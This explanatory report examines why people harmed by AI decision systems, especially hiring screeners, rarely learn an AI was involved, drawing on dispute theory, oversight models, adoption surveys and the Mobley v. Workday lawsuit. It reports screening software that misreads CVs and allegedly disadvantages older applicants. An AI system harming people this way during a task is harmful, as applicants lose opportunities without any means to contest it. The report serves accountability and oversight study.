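# Harm done by AI systems to people who do not know an AI was involved

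## What must a harmed person know before a complaint can change an AI system?

Organisations use AI systems to sort job applications, set loan terms, assess benefit claims and write to strangers. An affected person is anyone affected by a system's output or actions, whether or not they are its user or customer. Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the model or tool, and another, the deployer (an employer, a lender, a government agency), uses it on people. When a system does harm, complaints or a scandal sometimes lead the deployer or developer to change it, ending the harm. This depends on attribution, which means connecting the harm to the AI system and to the organisations that caused it. Many affected persons cannot make that connection because they have no sign that an AI was involved.

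A hypothetical case shows how much has to go right before a complaint can change an AI system. A bookkeeper with twelve years' experience applies for a payroll job. The employer rents screening software from a vendor, and the software misreads the date format on the CV, so an unbroken career appears to have a four-year gap. The software gives the application a low score, and no recruiter opens it. Two days later, the bookkeeper receives a polite e-mail saying that the employer has chosen other candidates.

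For a complaint to get that software fixed, the bookkeeper must first notice a loss, which is easy here because of the rejection e-mail. Someone who never saw the advertisement, because software chose who would see it, has lost a chance at the same job but received no e-mail. The bookkeeper must then think the rejection wrongful, though most rejections are an ordinary part of job hunting, and suspect software, though a hurried recruiter would explain the result equally well. Next, the bookkeeper must find out whose software it was and then complain, which takes time and may feel risky in a small trade. Finally, the complaint must reach someone who can change how the program reads dates, probably an engineer at the vendor, several steps away from the employer's recruitment inbox. If any of this fails to happen, the next applicant who writes dates the same way will be rejected too.

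### Complaints and scandals as a filter

Developers release AI tools, deployers try them, and both keep the ones that benefit them. Through this process, called selection, some AI behaviors spread while others disappear. A screening tool that saves recruiters a week of reading gets its contract renewed, and rival vendors copy it. A tool that brings lawsuits and bad press loses customers, or its developer rewrites it. Selection can work against a harmful tool without anyone examining the harm, as long as the harm causes problems for the people who choose the tool.

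A dissatisfied customer can make a company lose money by leaving. A rejected job applicant has nothing to cancel, so complaining, suing or calling a journalist are almost the only ways to make the loss affect the employer or the AI vendor. If applicants stay silent, the employer and vendor don't suffer for the harm, though whether the harmful behavior then spreads also depends on how much it earns them.

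Complaints can change an AI system when people can see what harmed them. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or use AI. Four ended within the year they began: the disputes over the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020, Stanford University's formula for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, the "wellness" chatbot of the US eating-disorders charity NEDA, and the South Korean chatbot Lee-Luda. In all four, the harm was immediate and people could trace it to a particular institution's decision. British school-leavers, for example, knew their grades, knew that an algorithm had produced them, and knew which government to complain to.

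Pi and colleagues contrast these examples with the lawsuit over Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants for many employers. The alleged discrimination affected thousands of applicants across many client firms. Workday argued that it merely supplied software. The court rejected that argument, but the case remains unresolved. The researchers conclude that attribution of harm is decisive early in a dispute, while the power to enforce a result matters more once somebody has won.

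However, the cases do not isolate the effect of attribution, because the four institutions in the quick cases also had easy alternatives (teachers could assess grades, a charity could switch off a chatbot). The sample also included only disputes in which identifiable people had made demands of an identifiable organisation. It therefore excludes harms that nobody attributed, and the 43 cases cannot show how many complaints never get started.

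### Naming, blaming, claiming

Sociologists of law studied why many injuries never lead to complaints long before machines screened CVs. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) objected that their field studied courts and lawsuits, although only a tiny fraction of the events that could lead to a lawsuit ever do. They proposed starting with the injured person and asking what has to change in that person's mind before a dispute can arise. In *Naming, blaming, claiming*, an interview with all three four decades later, Hammerslev describes the article as one of the most cited in the field.

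Their starting point is the "unperceived injurious experience". Some people who live downwind of a nuclear test site have developed cancer from the radiation, and some of those do not know that they are ill. They have suffered an injury and have no grievance. Three changes can follow:

- Naming is "saying to oneself that a particular experience has been injurious". Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took trouble with breathing for granted, and asbestosis became a ground for compensation only when they began to see it as a problem.
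- Blaming is attributing the injury to the fault of some other person or organisation. The worker holds the employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible, and now has a grievance.
- Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. If the other side refuses, delays or offers only part, there is a dispute.

Felstiner and colleagues held that most potential complaints are lost early, and that naming, or recognizing an experience as an injury, may be the step that matters most. They also drew on psychological research which found that people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury, or to say anything if they do. This applies to job applicants, because a form rejection can easily lead them to conclude that the other candidates were better.

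Reforms that make courts easier to use help people who already have a dispute. Those people tend to be better educated and better connected, so the reforms can widen the inequality they were meant to reduce. Similarly, a simpler complaint form on a vendor's website doesn't help a bookkeeper who has never heard of the vendor.

In *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a reply in the same journal issue, Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) objected that the three stages are indistinct and that many unperceived injuries will never enter a record. Both objections apply to harm done by AI systems. The bookkeeper might begin to think the rejection unfair only after learning from a news story that the employer uses screening software, so that blaming comes before naming. Felstiner and colleagues recognized that surveys would struggle to measure unperceived injuries, because asking people about symptoms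 changes what they notice. But they allowed that documents can sometimes reveal these injuries, as when a researcher finds house buyers with unfair loans by reading the contracts. Screening software may leave similar evidence in scores and logs, though the deployer and the developer hold them.

The asbestos worker also had an advantage over the bookkeeper, who can blame the employer and still miss the cause. The worker knew who the employer was and what material the job involved, so once the illness had a name, it was easy to see who and what might be responsible.

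### Fire alarms and police patrols

To an overseer, this dependence on complaints looks efficient. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) reproduces the paper's definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. Annual budget hearings are an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency and seek a remedy. The manual's example is the 2014 scandal over veterans who died while waiting for care. CNN, other media and the veterans department's own inspector general reported the delays, and Congress then investigated and legislated.

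Overseers like alarms because someone else does the watching. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe an alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that "comes free or nearly free to the boss". The threat of an alarm may also keep an agency performing well even if nobody raises one. Much of the oversight of AI works this way, through complaint-driven enforcement, in which an inquiry begins only after someone reports a harm.

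Relying on complaints assumes that someone close to the harm can see it and has reason to report it accurately. Cameron and Gordon review several ways the second assumption fails. In a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, clients of a public agency complain when it refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one, deserved or not, so complaints correct only wrongful refusals. Similarly, an applicant whom screening software wrongly favours will not complain, and the better candidate who lost the place cannot see how the two were compared. Cameron and Gordon also review work on judges who dissent to alert a higher court, in which a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the higher court stops listening. In their own analysis of elections, a warning from an interested party informs voters only if they can check it with almost no effort. An applicant's claim to have been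 rejected by an algorithm is very hard to check without the employer's records.

In the veterans' case, however, a few reporters and an inspector with access to files were enough to raise the alarm, without every patient understanding why the wait was so long. A scandal can start with one well-placed person, such as an employee, while ordinary complaints need many people who each know something.

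### Three kinds of ignorance

"People do not know that an AI was involved" describes several situations, and a remedy for one may not help in the others.

Some people do not know that they were harmed. They never saw an advertisement that others were shown, or they assumed that a worse loan offer was the going rate. Even people who suspect discrimination often cannot detect it, because each applicant sees only their own result, and a difference in rejection rates between groups becomes visible only across thousands of decisions. Telling these people that software took part in the decision identifies a possible cause of harm, but does not show them whether they were harmed.

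Others know that they lost something, and may be sure it was unjust, but do not know that an AI was involved. They complain about the recruiter, the caseworker or the bank's policy. Even if the complaint is valid, it puts no pressure on anyone to change the model, because the complainant is not thinking of the model and the person who reads the complaint may not be either.

The remaining people know that an AI acted but not which system it was, or who built or ran it. An employer may buy screening software from one firm that built it on another firm's model, and either firm may have updated its product since the decision. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI tools that review police body-camera video, explains that to contest a claim in such a review, a person needs to know that an AI generated it, which stretch of footage it rests on, the model version and the log of its output,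 and the system's error rates. The fact that an AI was involved is the easiest of these to provide. The people in the footage rarely see either the recording or the software's output.

### What a complaint can do without attribution

The bookkeeper could still get the job without knowing that an algorithm was involved. A letter asking the employer to look again, with the dates written out in full, would be enough if a recruiter read it. An appeal of a single decision depends on whether the decision was right, regardless of whether a clerk or a model made it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) lists several grounds for such a challenge, including wrong information about the person and neglected evidence that would have overturned the decision. A refused borrower who can show that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else has a complete argument against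 the refusal.

To challenge a decision, a person needs more than a stated reason for it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who learns that the lender refused because of a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. The applicant now understands the refusal but cannot test whether it was correct. Drawing on 168 legal cases, the paper finds that a challenge needs access to evidence to succeed, though access does not guarantee success.

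A successful appeal may also leave the system unchanged. The recruiter moves the bookkeeper's file to the interview pile, but the software goes on misreading dates. Felstiner and colleagues similarly noticed that some victims of defective products want the manufacturer to make safer ones, but courts award money to the individual instead. Pi and colleagues found a recent case in Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut the home-care hours of disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The state paid back what individuals had lost but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm, which it abandoned only after lawsuits and a public outcry. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, therefore argues that a proper review should be able to correct the rule as well as the outcome.

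Before a complaint can change an AI system, someone has to trace the harm to that system, but it need not be the person harmed. An employer knows what software it rents. If its recruitment office logged each successful appeal and noticed that a dozen of them concerned dates, it could trace the fault to the software and call the vendor, without any applicant knowing that an AI was involved. This works only if the office keeps such a log and has a reason to read it. Otherwise, someone outside the office has to make the connection.

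### The chain in numbers

The figures below illustrate how much a break in the chain matters. They are invented, not estimates. Suppose that a screening tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people. Of these, 30% suspect that something was wrong with the decision, and 20% of that group suspect software. Of those who suspect software, 5% complain, and half of the complaints reach an office that can change the tool. Not knowing whose software it was lowers the last two rates. The other columns show what happens if a notice tells people about the software and nothing else changes.

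| Step | No notice: 20% suspect software | Notice reaches most: 90% | Notice reaches all: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Suspect a wrong (30%) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Also suspect software | 600 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Complain (5%) | 30 | 135 | 150 |
| Reach the right office (50%) | 15 | about 68 | 75 |

Ten thousand wrongs lead to fifteen complaints. The notice multiplies that by four and a half, or by five if it is perfect. No measure that works on this step alone can raise the total above 75, because the shares at the other steps still multiply to 0.75%. If the perfect notice also named the right office, so that every complaint arrived, the total would be 150. Combining the perfect notice with a complaint procedure easy enough to double the 5% would also bring the total to 150, and making both improvements would bring it to 300.

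The arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, but they probably aren't. People who worked out for themselves that software rejected them are likely to be unusually determined, so those who learn it from a notice might complain less often. At a complaint rate of 2% instead of 5%, the 90% notice would yield 27 complaints instead of 68. Notices could also make people more likely to suspect a wrong. If learning about the software raised that share from 30% to 60%, the same notice would yield 135 complaints at the 5% rate. Finding out which effect is larger would require experience with real notices.

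A complaint's usefulness also depends on who receives it. If one vendor gets seventy-five letters about misread dates, it can see that its tool has a fault. If the same letters go to fifty separate employers, each able to drop the tool, each employer gets one or two and sees only an unhappy applicant. The letters also arrive mixed with others from people whom the tool rejected correctly and who feel just as aggrieved. A notice that prompts more valid complaints will also prompt more mistaken ones.

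A public scandal can raise several of the shares in the table at once. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago whom police strip-searched over a traffic citation. She won damages and talked about the case on television, and hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They already knew what had happened to them, but they learned from the broadcast that it was a wrong, that it had happened to others, and that someone had won damages from the police. If one publicised case doubled each of the first three shares in the example, to 60%, 40% and 10%, then 120 complaints would reach the right office, more than the perfect notice achieves. But this requires a first complainant who has already got through the whole chain, and only fifteen people do so in the example.

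## How many people are judged or contacted by AI without knowing it?

The worked example used a made-up figure, that 20% of the people who suspected a wrong also suspected software. To replace it with a real one, researchers would need to know whether an AI system had judged or contacted each person, and whether that person thought it had. Surveys of organisations give a rough idea of the first, and surveys of the public give a rougher idea of the second.

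### What organisations report

For late 2025, estimates of AI use by American business ran from 18% to 78%. The 18% is the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives and is the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks this difference between counting firms and counting workers explains most of the gap. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers.

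That can't be the whole explanation, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share rose only to 32% when the Census researchers weighted the answers to their own survey by employment. Allen suggests other causes. Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, some don't know what their firm uses (10–11% ticked "do not know"), and executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

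Neither figure measures how many firms use AI on people, because a firm that drafts press releases with a chatbot counts the same as one that rejects applicants with a model. SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 39% worked in organisations with AI in their HR function, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR. SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers in general. Its surveys earlier in 2025 had put AI use for HR tasks at 43%, according to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). The drop to 39% probably reflects a difference in samples or questions, rather than employers retreating from AI.

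Companies that sell to job seekers report much higher figures. Resume Genius (2026), which sells résumé-writing software, found that 87% of US hiring managers used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers surveyed said they used AI in hiring decisions. Both companies benefit if applicants worry that a machine will read their CV, which is a reason to check what the survey questions covered.

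The wording of the question matters most when hiring managers are asked whether software can reject applicants before anyone reads their applications. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. In another Resume Genius survey, covered in the same outlet's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. A further 19% said AI screened out some candidates using rules set by humans. Many employers may have a filter that rejects anyone without the right licence, which a manager could reasonably report as automatic rejection in the first survey and as screening by human rules in the second.

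Even the lower estimates imply that many applicants have dealt with such software. If one employer in ten sorted applications with AI, someone who applied to ten employers picked at random would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of applying to at least one that did. At SHRM's 27%, the chance would be 96%, although the 27% includes employers who use AI only to write job advertisements or schedule interviews. Large employers use AI more and receive more applications, which raises the chance.

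### Lenders, insurers and agencies

Lenders have scored borrowers with statistical models for decades, so the answer for credit depends on which models count as AI. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness among banks' uses of AI. In Britain, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of financial firms used AI. Of the uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). That figure covers every sort of decision, including automatically blocking suspicious payments, so it doesn't show how often AI is used to refuse loans. The British figures are also old, and the regulators ran a new survey in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance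 sector's 'connective tissue'* reports that, according to the software supplier Finastra, all but 1% of UK financial firms use AI.

US insurance regulators have better data because they collected it under their legal powers to examine insurers. Humphreys (2025) reports in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that 92% of 93 health insurers used AI, planned to, or planned to explore it. In earlier surveys, the figure was 88% for car insurers, 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers. Unlike the car and home surveys, the health and life surveys counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical method much older than the current wave of AI.

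The health survey also covered prior authorization, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before treatment. Of the 76 companies selling individual policies, 52 reported using or exploring AI to approve requests, and only 9 to deny them. AI could still affect who is refused, even when staff make the refusals. If software approves the easy requests and sends the rest to staff, the only patients staff can refuse are those whose requests the software did not approve.

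None of these surveys cover public agencies. The Census Bureau's survey, for instance, samples only businesses, so it can't show how many benefit offices use a model to assess claims.

| Who ran the survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau (Bonney and colleagues) | About 117,000 US businesses, from November 2025 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% |
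| SHRM, professional body | 1,722 HR professionals by its method note, 1,908 by its text, December 2025 | AI in recruiting | 27% |
| Resume Genius, résumé software | 1,000 hiring staff by its method note, 1,500 by its text, June 2026 | AI to screen applications | 58% |
| MyPerfectResume, résumé software | 1,000 HR employees, March 2026 | AI in hiring decisions | 73% |
| State insurance regulators (Humphreys) | 93 US health insurers, 2025 report | AI in use, planned or to be explored | 92% |
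| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | 118 UK financial firms, 2024 | AI anywhere in the firm | 75% |

There is even less data on how many people are contacted using AI. Among US firms that use AI, 52% use it for sales and marketing, the most common function, but this could include designing brochures as well as writing to strangers. In the Resume Genius survey, 27% of hiring managers used AI to communicate with candidates. Humphreys found 30 health insurers using or considering AI to choose whom to contact by post or telephone for individual policies. Someone chosen this way might get a call from a human agent and have no reason to think AI was involved.

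### What the public has heard, and wants to hear

The most direct US figures on awareness of AI in hiring come from Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), which is more than three years old. In that survey, 61% of adults had heard nothing at all about employers using AI in hiring, and only 7% had heard a lot. Among people who had applied for a job in the previous year, only half had some awareness of it.

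The 61% is probably too high now. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI in general rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, though the question changed slightly. But no newer survey seems to have replaced the hiring figure. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, published in September 2026, still cites Pew's 2023 results for American attitudes to AI in hiring.

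People who have heard that employers use AI may also not believe that one used it on them. Pew came closer to measuring personal experience in its 2026 survey, when it asked 5,119 adults, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" While 36% answered several times a day or more, 34% chose "less often", the lowest option, as Pew didn't offer "never". The question suits a chatbot that someone opens and types into much better than a score they never see. When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 1% named anything to do with work, employment or jobs, and another 1% named telemarketing, robocalls and advertisements.

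People can be unsure about AI even when it is in front of them. When asked whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 10% of respondents were not sure. For household devices, Pew first explained what the AI feature does, for example that some thermostats learn a household's heating pattern, and only 4% of thermostat owners were then unsure whether theirs used AI. The explanation may have helped, and owners can also check their thermostats, whereas rejected job applicants can't check the employer's software.

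Most people say they want more information. In a 2024 survey by the US nonprofit Consumer Reports, 83% wanted to know what personal information a hiring AI had used to judge them, and 93% wanted a chance to correct errors, according to Consumers' Checkbook. The question described a company that used AI to make hiring decisions, so the answers show how much detail people want once they know AI is involved. Agreeing in a survey also takes little effort, and the 83% would not necessarily all read a notice. Employers have an obvious reason not to disclose that they use AI, since 66% of adults in Pew's 2023 report would not want to apply to an employer that used it to help make hiring decisions.

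Some organisations do tell people. In the Resume Genius survey, 35% of hiring managers said their company always disclosed AI use in interviews or evaluations, 26% said it sometimes did and 20% said it did not. The other 19% said their company did not use AI for this, so about 43% of those whose companies used it said they always disclosed it. Humphreys found that 36% of health insurers went beyond the disclosures required by US credit-reporting law and told consumers how they collected and used data for purposes such as claims and prior authorization. Neither survey checked whether people noticed or understood what they were told.

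### Why asking people can't settle it

Consumers' Checkbook states that "most applicants have no idea when decisions are made by AI". This may well be true, but the article gives no measurement for it, and an ordinary survey could not supply one. People who don't suspect that software rejected them will answer that no AI has judged them, and so will people whom only humans judged. An applicant who has read that machines screen most CVs may also wrongly blame software for a recruiter's decision. As AI gets more publicity, both correct and mistaken suspicions should become more common, so a rising share of people reporting AI would not prove that people were getting better at spotting it.

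The share of people screened by software and the share who believe they were screened give only a range for the share who were screened without knowing it. Suppose employers' records showed that software had screened 60 of 100 applicants, and 40 of the same 100 believed it had screened them. Subtracting 40 from 60 gives the correct number of unaware people, 20, only if all 40 believers are right. If software screened none of those 40, all 60 whom it did screen are unaware. In general, if a share *u* of people were screened and a share *b* believe they were, the unaware share lies between *u* − *b* (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *u* and 1 − *b*. When both shares are 50%, anywhere from none to half of the applicants could be unaware.

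The actual surveys don't give even these limits, because SHRM counted HR staff's organisations rather than applicants, and Pew asked people what they had heard rather than what they believed had happened to them.

### A study that could measure it

To count the people who do not know an AI was involved, a researcher would have to compare deployers' records with what the people in those records believed. For each application, the records would need to show what the software did and whether a person opened the file. Soon after the decision, and before any notice about AI, the researcher would ask a random sample of applicants who or what they thought had made it. The sample would have to include people judged only by humans, because otherwise everyone who suspected software would appear to be right.

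Linking survey answers to screening records would show how often people screened by software realise it, and how often other people wrongly suspect it. In the example above, suppose half of the 60 screened applicants realised that software had screened them, and a quarter of the other 40 wrongly suspected it had. Then, of the 40 respondents who believed software had screened them, 30 were right and 10 were wrong. Another 30 applicants were screened without knowing it.

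A question that mentions software can create the suspicion it is meant to measure, so the researcher could instead ask half of the sample an open question about why they thought they were rejected. The researcher would also have to decide whether a score counts as AI involvement if the recruiter ignored it. Getting the records may be the hardest part, since an employer that shared them would be helping to show how many applicants it had left unaware that AI was involved.

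No published study seems to have compared records of AI decisions in hiring, credit or insurance with what the people affected believed, although researchers have obtained such records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which the researchers treat as equivalent to rejection because the employers had too many applicants to review by hand. They describe their study as the first to observe deployed hiring algorithms across several employers using a single vendor. The data include each applicant's scores but not what the applicant believed about the decision.

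These applicants would also be an unusual group to survey, because they had played a series of online games on the pymetrics platform and so knew that some kind of test was involved. They may not have known that a model scored how they played, or that a low score probably meant no recruiter would consider them. A survey could measure how many of them did not know these things. Software that reads CVs requires nothing extra from applicants, so measuring how many notice it would need records from a different vendor.

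## Can a rejected job applicant find out that software screened them out?

A rejected applicant usually can't find out from anything the employer sends. The hour of a rejection e-mail or the web address of an application form can make an applicant suspect that software was involved, and both clues appear in recent US lawsuits. But checking that suspicion requires records that only employers and software vendors hold. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the older of the two lawsuits, the parties still disagree after nearly four years about whom the software screened.

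### What the recruiter sees and what the applicant sees

Screening software can score applications, rank them or filter some of them out. Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills named in the job posting and in the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Employers choose whether to switch it on. Under the HiredScore name, Workday also sells Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters who have a new job to fill. People whom Fetch passes over don't get a rejection, because they have no application under way.

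Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, ranks job applicants. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes its method, drawing partly on a blog post by an Eightfold engineer. First, a language model compares the applicant's history with the job description, and can treat a data scientist at an insurer as similar to a machine-learning engineer at a fintech company. The software then works out more specific features, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, whether the job fits their career so far, and how closely they resemble employees who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, which recruiters can use to sort applicants.

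Software can screen applicants out by ranking them, even if it rejects no one. If a recruiter has 400 applications and reads only the top 40, the other 360 go unread because of their rank, and the recruiter may later close all of those files with one click. The complaint alleges that employers using Eightfold typically review only the highly ranked candidates.

Applicants often get an automatic rejection or no response at all, according to *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots* (Weber, 2025). An applicant can get the same form e-mail whether software labelled them "low" or ranked them 200th, they lacked a licence the employer requires, or a recruiter read their application carefully and turned it down.

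### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

Derek Mobley, an IT professional in North Carolina, applied for more than 100 jobs while unemployed between 2017 and 2019 and over the next few years. Every employer either rejected him or never replied. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, and Mobley wondered who could be reading applications at that hour. American Bazaar (2026) reports that he remembered thinking, "This is not a human." Weber adds that Mobley had noticed that many of the employers used Workday's recruiting platform.

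The timing of Mobley's rejections suggested that a program was involved, and the shared platform suggested whose program it was. He could see this pattern only because he had been rejected more than a hundred times. Someone who applies for five jobs might never notice either clue.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not identify a specific practice that caused the harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley filed a new complaint with more detail about his applications and rejections. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. She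 relied on "the sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions" and on the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

This was enough for the lawsuit to proceed, but it is weak evidence that an AI judged the application. A fast reply in the middle of the night shows that a program sent an e-mail, but the program may only have applied a rule that the employer wrote. Judge Lin later explained that Workday would not be responsible in that case, because its software would be no different from a spreadsheet used to sort applicants. Workday maintains that its AI features cannot reject anyone unless the employer participates in some way, although its website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". If Workday is right, something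 other than its AI may have caused the 1:50 a.m. rejection. An employer can also remove this clue by holding every rejection until 9 a.m. on a weekday.

### Telling the other applicants

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin granted preliminary certification of a collective action on the age claim. In a collective action, people with similar claims can sue together, but each has to join individually. Preliminary certification only means that the court approves a notice to people who might want to join. The court did not decide whether Workday discriminated.

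For the notice to go out, the court had to say whom it was for. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday had "denied employment recommendations". Judge Lin spelled out what this meant:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

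Workday argued that it never recommends anyone, so the collective had no members. Judge Lin answered that someone with a "low" label could count as a person denied a recommendation, and left the parties to agree on how to treat the other labels. She also held that members did not have to show they would have got the job. To ask the court to stop a practice, they only had to show that they had competed on unequal terms and planned to apply through Workday again.

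Workday also objected to the number of people a notice might reach. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might file claims. Judge Lin rejected this objection, writing, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

However, the people who received the notice could not tell whether it applied to them. They knew their age and perhaps remembered seeing Workday's name on a form, but they did not know whether the employer had switched on an AI feature. The plaintiffs proposed letting applicants pick the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. According to HR Dive, Workday objected that this would be unfair to its customers and might hurt its competitive position. In the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), Judge Lin accepted that publishing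 the customer list could harm Workday, and required applicants to type in the names of employers themselves.

The court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out the process two days later. Applicants would use an online form to list every employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An independent administrator would compare those names with Workday's confidential list of employers that had used its AI features. Applicants with a match could join the lawsuit, and the lawyers would then ask the employers how the software had assessed each application. The order did not require the administrator to tell applicants which of the employers they had named were on Workday's list.

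The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice and spread it through social media rather than through Workday's platform, where every eligible person had applied. The notice reached people who happened to see an advertisement or a news story, and they then had to remember applications they had made up to five years earlier. The court approved the notice plan in December 2025, and people had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026).

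More than 15,000 people joined. If each rejected applicant accounted for a hundred of the 1.1 billion rejections, there would be 11 million such applicants, and about one in 730 would have joined. This comparison is rough, because many applicants were too young to join or had applied only to employers with the AI features switched off. Still, far more people joined than the handful who had connected their rejections to Workday in court papers before the notice. To join, applicants needed to know only their age and that they had applied through Workday. They did not need to have noticed a rejection sent at a strange hour or suspected a bot. The administrator did the rest, which applicants could not do themselves.

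### Scored, or only rejected?

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin widened the lawsuit by ruling that the plaintiffs could also use California's employment discrimination law, even though some of them live and applied outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable under that law only if its customers were. An applicant therefore does not have to prove a claim against the employer before succeeding against the developer. The judge struck out one plaintiff's new race claim, and a theory that Workday was liable for how it hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

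On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify class actions as well, covering race, sex, age and disability. A class action can include people who have done nothing to join, so it could help applicants who never suspected that software was involved.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately. Workday argues that responsibility for a rejection can therefore be judged only job by job.

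Workday says "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the applications of the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

These are one party's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. The plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Their earlier filings rely on proof that doesn't depend on any single applicant's experience. In their 2025 motion, they argued that if the scores are systematically worse for older people, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to Workday's "policy of using algorithmic decision-making tools", as HR Dive reported. Judge Lin accepted at the preliminary stage that statistics about the whole system could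 settle the question for everyone. Such statistics would answer Workday's point about identical outcomes, but they would not show that a particular member belongs in the collective, which her opt-in order had already made the plaintiffs' burden to prove.

Comparing the 112 employers with the nearly 500 shows how little an applicant can learn from a rejection. Fewer than one in five of the employers in the declarations had a challenged feature switched on, so an applicant who saw Workday's name on a form and blamed its AI for the rejection would usually have been wrong.

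But the comparison is poor evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail anyway. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, according to a Workday witness whom the plaintiffs cite in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Suppose older applicants get offers from 8% of their applications when the feature is off and 4% when it is on. The feature has halved their chances, yet 92% of their applications fail without it and 96% fail with it. Someone who applied to three employers with the feature on and three with it off would probably describe all six the same way.

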